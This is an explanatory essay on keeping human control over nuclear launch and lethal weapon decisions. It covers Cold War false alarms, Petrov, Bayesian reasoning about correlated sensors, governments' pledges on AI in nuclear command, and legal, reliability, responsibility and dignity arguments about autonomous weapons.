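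Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may have come closest to taking one of these alarms to the president. In the usual account, he was told in a 3 a.m. phone call that some 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming, and another call cancelled the warning shortly before he would have woken Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the episode to 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because the 1979 alarm came during the morning in Washington, not overnight.

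In 1979 Brown found the outcome reassuring and credited a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In June 1980 he told Carter that the situation was very serious and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. In another memorandum that year, which Time later described, he expected more misleading indications but saw "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable action. He also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

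The officers did well, but under favorable conditions. They could check sensor readings that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and neither alarm came during a confrontation with Moscow. Even so, bomber crews started their engines and command aircraft took off in response to the false alarms. A rival who noticed such precautions during a crisis could have mistaken them for preparations to strike.

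### Stanislav Petrov

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new Soviet early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. The computer reported that a missile had left a US base, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

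David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Petrov, gives his reasons. Petrov thought that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radars did not confirm the launches, although at first the missiles would have been too far away for radar to detect. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as the heat of rocket engines.

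Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often say, but nobody can know. He had no authority to launch anything. His report went to superiors who would soon have had their own radar data, and the Soviet leadership would have decided whether to fire. If he had reported the alarm as real, they might or might not have waited. Much of the detail also rests on his memory, since the story became public only in the 1990s.

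Petrov's case is a weak basis for estimating how often people catch such errors. If an officer had once reported a false warning as real and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no historians left to record it, so the historical record would show only successes whether human review was reliable or merely lucky. Petrov thought his engineering training had helped, and that a colleague with a purely military background might have passed the warning on as real. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log, which may have discouraged other officers from overruling the computer.

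Programmers could have written his rule about five missiles into the software. His doubt about the satellites would have been harder to automate, because it came from knowing how the system had been built and rushed into service. A classifier can give an odd signal a low confidence score, but it has no information about its own history unless someone supplies it.

### How much an alarm is worth

Petrov and the American officers were all informally estimating how likely an alarm was to be real, which probability theory can calculate exactly. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms would therefore be real.

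This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

The sensor is wrong on only one quiet day in 10,000, but quiet days are so much more common than attacks that nearly all its alarms are false. What happens next depends on the second source of evidence. Suppose another sensor has the same accuracy:

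| Second sensor | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| Fully independent, also gives an alarm | 99% |
| Also gives an alarm; 1 in 100 false alarms comes from a fault both sensors share | 49% |
| Also gives an alarm; 1 in 10 false alarms comes from a shared fault | 9% |
| Also gives an alarm; every false alarm comes from a shared fault | 1% |
| Fully independent, gives no alarm | 0.01% |

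Even a small chance that two alarms will fail from the same cause removes most of the value of the second. In 1980 several command centres had alarming displays, but they all got their data from one minicomputer, so they were hardly better evidence than a single display. The reports of five launches that Petrov received likewise came from one satellite system. In 1979 the officers had working sensors that had detected nothing, which is the evidence in the table's last row.

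The result depends on two starting figures, and both are guesses. The real warning system gave four false alarms in seven months, or about one every 50 days. At that rate, an alarm on an ordinary day would mean about a one in 20,000 chance of attack. But in a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand, and an alarm from the same sensor in the example would then be real about 91% of the time. An officer is right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but a false alarm is also most dangerous then because everyone who sees it has good reason to believe it.

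The table also applies to AI. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes, and there are no real nuclear attacks from which to measure how often they do. So a commander told that both models agree cannot tell which row of the table applies.

### What Perry, McNamara, Nunn and Moniz concluded

Several former US officials concluded from this history that leaders need more time and better safeguards, and that having a person decide is not enough protection.

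William Perry was the Pentagon's head of research during the alarms and defence secretary from 1994 to 1997. He often described how a NORAD watch officer phoned him at night to say that the computers showed 200 missiles on their way. In *The Button* (2020), he and Tom Collina argue that a president is more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake than to face a deliberate surprise attack. They want the United States to give up launch on warning, retire the silo missiles that encourage it and end the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons first.

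Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports the silo missiles, disputes the history in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War*, which relies on an inquiry by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The memoranda largely support him on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when nobody came near to ordering a launch. They are weaker evidence against Perry's argument, which concerns alarms over many years, some of which could come during a crisis.

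Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, worried more about the people making the decisions. In the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) he said that rational leaders had come close to nuclear war and that luck had prevented it. He had learned in 1992 that Soviet tactical nuclear warheads were already in Cuba when he and his colleagues were considering an invasion. They had full control over their decisions and no machine had misled them, but they did not know about warheads that could have turned an invasion into a nuclear war. McNamara concluded that human fallibility and nuclear weapons could not safely coexist indefinitely, and in 2005 he called for an end to keeping missiles ready for immediate launch.

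Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, led the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. They have pressed for steps to give leaders more time to decide, including in their 2019 article *The Return of Doomsday*. They also want every nuclear power to carry out a "fail-safe" review, a search of its own forces, warning systems and communications for ways that an accident, a cyberattack, a false warning or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act it passed in December 2021. A government can do this alone, without a treaty or inspectors, but the findings are mostly secret, so a rival learns little about whether the problems have been fixed.

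In a 2007 newspaper article with Perry, Nunn and George Shultz, another former secretary of state, Kissinger also called on the nuclear powers to increase warning time by changing how they deployed their weapons.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that they may be easier to destroy. If crews need hours to make a missile ready, an attacker has hours to hit it, and a government that puts its missiles back on alert during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack. This objection is strong for a country that depends on silos and much weaker for one with submarines at sea. In the Bayesian example, the extra minutes are valuable because they give a second, independent sensor time to confirm or contradict the first.

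### AI that launches, warns, plans or advises

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He thinks the public debate, which usually focuses on a computer launching them by itself, distracts from the realistic cases.

The nearest historical example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in 1985. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. According to Hoffman, senior commanders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the leadership failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command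 rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers.

As far as is known, Perimeter therefore kept a human in the loop. But the officers in the bunker would have had only the system's sensor readings and the silence from Moscow to judge by, and perhaps no independent way to check what either meant. The system could also have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who believed that retaliation was certain even after his death had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but the role that people now have in it is not public.

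Some strategists also see advantages in automating nuclear threats. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make such threats more effective. An enemy might doubt that a leader would retaliate once deterrence had failed and retaliation could save no one. A machine set to retaliate automatically would remove that doubt, but it would also remove the chance to stop after a false alarm.

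Other uses of AI leave the launch decision to people but affect the steps before it. Software can combine sensor readings to warn that an attack is under way. It can help staff plan long before any war, for example by choosing flight paths for cruise missiles. It can also suggest options or predict an enemy's response, and researchers have already tested language models on this in simulated nuclear crises. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, regards these indirect effects as the greater danger. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) warns of AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", both inside the nuclear forces and in the ordinary military systems around them.

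Lin gives an example in which AI has no part in nuclear command. An AI authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war disables some that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the side that loses them may think a nuclear strike is coming. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not cover this AI.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain's defence AI strategy of the same year promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France used wording close to the American text in a joint paper submitted to a UN conference. These are political statements that a later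 government can withdraw. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting AI launch nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. This declaration is not a prohibition with penalties. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on autonomous launch did not become law, and the Senate's 2026 defence bill contains a launch ban. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, a White House security memorandum of October 2024 prohibited using AI to get round existing launch procedures, but a president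 can replace such a memorandum.

China moved more slowly. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, it declined to sign a non-binding declaration that people should make the key decisions on nuclear use, according to an AFP report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). On 16 November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Asia Financial. The Chinese government's summary made the same point. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. Their statement covers less than the American pledge of 2022, since it mentions the decision but not the actions that inform it.

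On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Mexico, demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the earlier committee vote, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, but not China, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

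Three governments voted against the resolution on human control after promising such control themselves. One possible reason is that the resolution applies to entire command and communications systems, while their joint paper applies only to "critical" actions, and each government can judge which actions those are. The United States also objected to UN rules as such. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US complaint that a companion resolution on military AI could lead towards "a global governance regime", and describes the nuclear vote as consistent with that outlook.

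The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026. After a September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 20 November, after the two presidents had met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives only the American account, and in it Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack would surely count as a major operation, so this understanding is broader than the 2024 one, but it is also looser, because a human can be involved without being in control. Udinmwen, in *Trump and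 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

China has made a joint statement with one US president and reportedly reached an understanding with the next, but it has not supported the UN text. Russia's position is harder to establish. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to the president and permits nuclear use after reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, which would allow launch on warning. No comparable Russian pledge about AI is publicly known, and Russia voted against both UN resolutions of 2025. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine had boycotted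 the conference.

### When software chooses the evidence

Lin tests the pledges with an imaginary system in which software interprets all the satellite and radar data without human help and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation to approve or reject. This satisfies any promise that a person will make the decision, although the leader knows only what the software has supplied about the attack. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt, adds to the problem, and the leader may have no other evidence to consider.

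The Biden-Xi statement would allow such a system. The American pledge of 2022 might not, because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president, though it does not define those actions. Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets. A government could say that a human remains in the loop because an officer forwards the software's conclusion.

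Lin also argues that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the 1979 test scenario for a real attack. That depends on which data it received. The false attack appeared on the NORAD display while the satellites and radars were detecting nothing. An AI that received only the contaminated data would have made the mistake, and faster than the staff did, but one connected directly to the sensors could have noticed the contradiction, perhaps sooner than people. Lin's example is better evidence against relying on a single path for the data than for the claim that an AI must fail.

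For the same reason, a useful pledge would have to mention evidence as well as decisions. US practice already seeks confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radar. If one model processes both sets of readings before anyone sees them, a fault in the model can affect both, and the chance that two alarms mean a real attack may be closer to 9% than 99%. Officers could keep the benefit of two sensors if they could see at least one set of readings that the shared software had not processed, and had the authority and a few minutes to use it.

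### Uses that could reduce the risk

Lin does not want to keep AI out of nuclear forces. He expects some uses to make them safer, and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, likewise revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain brings both opportunities and risks. Lin proposes six signs that a use is less dangerous:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- businesses already do something similar;
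- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear way to tell whether the output was right;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- someone can limit the damage if the AI fails.

He does not combine these into a score, but thinks that a use makes more sense the more of them it has.

Predicting which missile parts will soon fail has nearly all of these features. Airlines and factories do similar work, an unnecessary replacement costs little, and mechanics can inspect the part. Lin also suggests using AI to control access to weapons. The Department of Defense continuously checks the people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as drug misuse, money trouble or security violations, and software could pick out information for a person to review. Dangerous insiders are rare, so most of the flags would be false, for the same reason as in the warning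 example. But reviewers would have days to interview someone and check the facts, and a mistake would mainly harm the employee under suspicion. Software could also help guards confirm identities, such as by recognising how a person walks.

Deciding whether a missile attack is under way has almost none of the six features. A mistake could start a nuclear war, people have only minutes to review a warning, engineers have no real attacks to test the software on, and no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Lin still lists combining sensor data among the uses that might help, and says that AI could either resolve conflicting signals faster or produce more false ones. Much depends on what the software is for. In 1979 and 1980, it would have been useful to have a program that alerted officers when a display showed missiles that no satellite or radar had detected. A program that combined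 the conflicting readings into a single confidence score would have hidden the information the officers used.

Lin adds that the danger of any warning system depends on the weapons a country would launch in response. If a country gave up the silo missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground, it would have no need to launch them on warning. Its leaders could wait half an hour and see whether any warheads landed, so a false alarm would matter much less. Lin leaves open whether the United States should give up its silo missiles.

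## The arguments for leaving lethal decisions to people

Hardly anyone wants a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because one mistake could kill millions. The case for human control is less obvious with conventional weapons, because a single mistake usually kills fewer people and soldiers make deadly mistakes too. Lawyers and philosophers have made four main arguments for leaving these decisions to people as well. Some apply mainly to attacks on people, some depend on how well machines perform, and only one clearly applies to a machine that never hits the wrong target.

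### The legal argument

1. Whoever plans or decides on an attack has a legal duty to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. These judgments depend on the circumstances of each strike, and no software can make them reliably.
3. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and so cannot make them either.
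4. Using an autonomous weapon is therefore unlawful, unless its user limits it so tightly that a person can judge every possible strike in advance.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, holds roughly this position. Its fullest current statement of it is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

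Few governments dispute that the legal duties fall on people, but lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each time a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the user must consider every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period of use. If a weapon's entire mission counted as one attack, its commander could make a broader and easier judgment.

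In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro asks for more than the ICRC does. He wants a human to make an informed decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, and he finds this requirement implicit in existing law because the law presupposes human fighters. That inference is weak. The people who wrote the treaties assumed human fighters because no other kind existed, which does not mean they prohibited other kinds.

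The claim that software cannot make the judgments is harder to assess. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected from attack, but if he is helping the enemy, soldiers may attack him during the theft. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. Asaro contrasts such questions with chess, where the rules need no interpretation.

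He was answering a proposal to write the law into a robot's software as a set of constraints, with an "ethical governor" to block forbidden actions. Machine learning has since produced programs that do many things nobody could have written down as rules, so a machine may be able to make a judgment even if nobody can reduce it to a formula. But a program needs examples with known answers to learn from. Engineers can check whether a vehicle was a tank, whereas no later observation will settle a disagreement among experienced officers about whether nine civilian deaths were excessive. Learned behaviour also tends to be opaque, and the ICRC says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand or predict is like firing blind.

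Whether the premise about what the user knows holds depends largely on the target. Tanks, warships and radars are military by nature and will still be military an hour later, but a lorry that soldiers have borrowed may be carrying fleeing civilians by then. The ICRC therefore wants limits on most autonomous weapons and bans on only two kinds, as its representative Gisel stressed in August 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

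Other lawyers accept much of this and conclude that existing law is enough. If a weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters in a certain place, the law already forbids using it there. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, made this case in a 2013 reply to campaigners for a ban. His reply is convincing against the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, but it does not answer the complaint that governments will apply a general duty very differently unless they agree on specific limits.

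### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, objects to holding machines to a standard of perfection. He expects them only to obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear. It can also combine data from more sensors than a person can, and it will not retaliate for the deaths of comrades.

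Robots also need not interpret what they see to fit what they expect. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing. Arkin attributes the error partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.

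He also cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq:

- About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was unnecessary.
- 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say yes.

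These figures are good evidence that people often fall short of the law. They do not measure how often soldiers attack the wrong target or compare soldiers with machines. An autonomous missile would not stop a soldier from kicking a prisoner. Arkin himself lists telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain.

Asaro's better reply is that most of these benefits do not require autonomy. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its operator out of danger. If software can recognise civilians better than a person can, it can warn the person or block the shot. The Vincennes case supports Asaro as much as it supports Arkin, because the computer had the right information and the crew needed to notice it. Asaro's solution fails only where there is no time for a person to act or no radio link.

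Machines that feel no anger may also have no basis for refusing an order. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns (2013) doubts that robots could tell legal orders from illegal ones. If a government wanted to commit atrocities, replacing soldiers with Arkin's obedient robot would remove one of the few remaining obstacles, the chance that soldiers would refuse.

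### The responsibility argument

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try if an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his example the machine makes no targeting error. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
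2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot either, once the weapon is really choosing its own targets.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires suffering and nobody can make a machine suffer in the relevant way.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow supports the opening premise by arguing that without an identifiable culprit, nobody can prosecute war crimes, and armies will commit more of them. He also thinks that accountability is a form of respect people owe their enemies, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody to blame.

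The step about the commander is the most disputed. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that go astray, and that existing autonomous weapons are similar. His argument concerns future machines with something like beliefs and goals of their own. He compares them to child soldiers, who make too many choices for their commander to control but understand too little to deserve full blame.

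*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal as Sparrow's, finds this middle position incoherent. It argues that if a machine makes genuine decisions, it is responsible for them, and otherwise the people behind it are. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair answer, since children do make decisions for which adults hesitate to blame them. But the example also suggests a different conclusion about the commander, because most people readily blame an officer who sends children into battle, even if he could not predict what each child would do.

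The same reasoning applies to unpredictable weapons. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and still uses it near civilians, has accepted that risk. So the more unpredictable a weapon is known to be, the easier it is to blame the person who chose it. The remaining gap covers careful commanders whose well-tested weapons fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. That gap exists for ordinary weapons too, as when a shell has a faulty fuse.

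However, someone can be morally to blame without being convicted. Heyns explains that under the usual rule, commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. An officer who does not understand the software may not be liable under this rule. Heyns suggests naming the responsible person before each use, recording what the weapon does, and reviewing the footage after every lethal attack.

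In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which someone of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This consent meets much of Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander is unfair. But it would not give relatives a reason for the death, and it is worth little if the person who accepts responsibility never faces a penalty. The draft text at UN talks has the same weakness. It says that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. That rules out blaming the weapon but does not settle which person to blame.

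### The dignity argument

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless someone who understands what killing means has considered that person's life and decided to take it.
2. A machine does not understand what killing means.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a human target, no person has considered that individual's life.
4. Using autonomous weapons against people is therefore wrong, however accurate they are.

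Heyns argues that machines should not have power over life and death, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall, because "machines lack morality and mortality." Asaro compares killing with a trial, where a defendant has a right to put his case to people who can question whether a rule fits his circumstances. He argues that a more accurate computer would not satisfy that right. Human Rights Watch renewed the appeal to dignity in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*.

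The opening premise would also rule out much ordinary warfare, because a gunner who shells a position on a map has not considered the life of anyone there. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether autonomous weapons differ from ordinary ones in this way. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy's humanity. A reply in the same journal under almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), finds no real difference on this point between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept. Sparrow had conceded that the case for calling the weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had claimed, though he still supported a ban. He thinks that if the robot is only a means by which a soldier kills, what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention.

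A more modest version of the argument holds up against the comparison with artillery. Heyns grants that soldiers are capable of depravity, but says they can also show "some measure of grace and compassion". A machine that meets the legal minimum will never spare someone it may lawfully kill. Arkin unintentionally lends this some support by citing a claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement. Historians doubt the figure, but reluctance to kill is well attested, and an autonomous weapon would remove it. On this version, the loss is greatest when the weapon replaces a soldier who would have seen the target's face, and small when it replaces an artillery shell.

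The dignity argument, in any version, does not fit neatly with a rule that allows autonomous attacks on objects but not on people. A warship is an object with perhaps 200 people aboard, and a weapon that selects the ship by its radar signature kills them without anyone having considered them as individuals. Supporters of the legal argument can explain why the ship is a safer target than a person on foot, but supporters of the dignity argument cannot, unless they say that dignity depends on what the sensor is designed to detect.

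*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, adds that dehumanisation affects those who kill as well as those who die. It argues that official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint, and that autonomous weapons strengthen both of these influences. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could test it, unlike the claim that a machine's victim suffers a special kind of wrong.

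### The reliability argument

1. A system that works well in tests may fail unpredictably in other conditions.
2. War regularly produces such conditions, partly because the enemy tries to create them.
3. Copies of the same software share the same flaws, so one error can occur in many weapons at once.
4. People can notice some of these errors and stop them from spreading.
5. People should therefore keep control, especially where errors would be very costly.

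If an autonomous weapon passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will look for different ones. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

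Shared flaws matter even when the average error rate is the same. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will do so each day, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 drones run the same software, and on 1% of days some unusual condition, such as a new kind of camouflage, makes all of them attack the wrong target. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but all 1,000 happen on one day in 100. An enemy who discovers the condition can also choose when to create it.

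Shared errors are more dangerous in machines than in people, even though engineers can correct every copy of a program overnight and nobody can retrain an army so quickly. A thousand drones can attack before anyone has examined the first result. People share errors too, which makes the difference smaller: one false intelligence report can mislead a battalion, and one unlawful order can produce a massacre.

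This argument does not always require a person to approve each strike. If a commander releases ten drones instead of a thousand and checks the results before sending more, a shared error can cause at most ten wrong attacks. An operator who can stop the remaining drones after the first bad strike also limits the damage, unless the strikes all happen at once. The argument assumes that people notice errors, and experiments have tested that assumption.

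### A gun, a surrender and a strike near civilians

The first example is a gun on a warship that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. A missile flying just above the waves might appear over the horizon 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it would arrive in less than a minute and a half, and the gun can reach it only in the last few seconds. The target is a weapon with nobody aboard, so the dignity argument does not apply. The captain can usually judge in advance whether such a shot is lawful, and is responsible for switching the gun on. According to the ICRC, people supervise these guns and can suspend their fire.

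Reliability is still a problem. In 1991 an American frigate's gun, operating automatically, fired at decoys released by the battleship Missouri, and several rounds hit the battleship. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. These accidents are good reasons to limit where the gun may point and when it is on. Requiring approval for each burst would mainly make the ship easier to sink. If the system can also fire at aircraft with people aboard, including airliners, the other three objections apply again.

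A surrendering soldier is a much harder case. The ICRC points out that a soldier who bends to put down his rifle and raises his arms could look similar, to a sensor, to one raising a rifle to shoot. No single gesture proves that a soldier is surrendering. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A wounded man may lie still or wave incoherently. A soldier who surrenders or is wounded can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds, long after someone has activated the weapon.

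An army that used large numbers of such weapons, knowing the weapons could not recognise surrender, might also violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* repeated that it was "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

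The best reply is that a robot can wait before it shoots. Heyns acknowledges that a frightened soldier may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if someone fired at it. This is plausible for a ground robot guarding a position, but not for a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because the drone must commit to the attack before it can find out whether anyone will fire at it.

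Sparrow's puzzle largely disappears in this realistic version, because the machine has failed to recognise a surrender rather than decided to murder prisoners. A commander who knew of that limitation and sent the machine where soldiers were likely to surrender is responsible. The legal argument is strong here, and so is the modest version of the dignity argument, since a person in the machine's place might show mercy.

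Finally, suppose an enemy command post occupies part of an apartment building, and software estimates that a strike would kill six civilians. Roughly, the rule of proportionality allows the attack only if

expected civilian harm ≤ *k* × expected military advantage

where *k* stands for how much harm a given advantage can justify. Real judgments are not this tidy. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, and states disagree about whether to weigh each strike separately or as part of a larger attack. But the formula separates what software can estimate from what it cannot. It may predict the harm better than any officer, and perhaps the advantage too. No measurement will reveal the right value of *k*.

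A commander could set *k* in advance and let the weapon apply it. She would then be responsible for a moral judgment about strikes she knows nothing about. But military advantage changes. A post may be vital on the morning of an offensive and nearly worthless that evening, when its army is already retreating, and a weapon released in the morning may still be using the morning's value. If *k* itself was wrong, every weapon with that setting would repeat the mistake. The legal and reliability arguments therefore support a fresh human judgment close to the time of the strike whenever civilians are likely to be nearby.

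### If machines become more accurate than soldiers

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) uses the ICRC's distinction between objections that depend on the limits of technology and objections that do not. Suppose that in some setting soldiers attack the wrong target once in 100 attacks, and a machine once in 200.

The legal argument about distinction would then lose most of its force in that setting. Heyns considers whether armies might have a duty to use the machine, as some human rights groups have said about precision bombs. The legal argument about proportionality would still hold, because recognizing targets better does not determine how many deaths a target is worth. The reliability argument would also hold if the machine's errors came in clusters. The responsibility argument would apply to fewer wrongful deaths, but responsibility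 for any that remained would be just as hard to assign.

If machines attacked the wrong target five fewer times in every 1,000 attacks than soldiers did, only the dignity argument would be unaffected. But the victims of those five extra attacks have dignity too, and anyone who holds the argument absolutely would have to tell their families that a human error was preferable to a lower risk from a machine. Some philosophers look for a position between permission and a ban. Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's view "Prohibitionism" and finds much to say for it, but develops an alternative.

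Asaro would avoid choosing between dignity and saving lives by giving the accurate software to a human decision-maker. This works if the person and the software together do better than the software alone, but not if the person adds delay and mistakes. For most current uses against people, nobody has published battlefield evidence to show which is true, so the legal and reliability arguments are a sounder basis for policy than dignity alone.

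### When the machine only recommends

The ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its position paper, but all four arguments apply to them to some degree. The legal duties fall on the officer who approves the strike, and she cannot fulfil them if she sees only a name and a score. Reliability matters as much as it does for weapons, because one software flaw can put hundreds of wrong entries on a target list.

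In 2007, Sparrow anticipated the problem of blame. He described research on cockpit systems that would turn radar data into icons showing which aircraft were hostile. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for a decision based on the machine's. There is at least a person to question, which may not be true with an autonomous weapon. But an army could also make the pilot take the blame for a system she had no means of checking.

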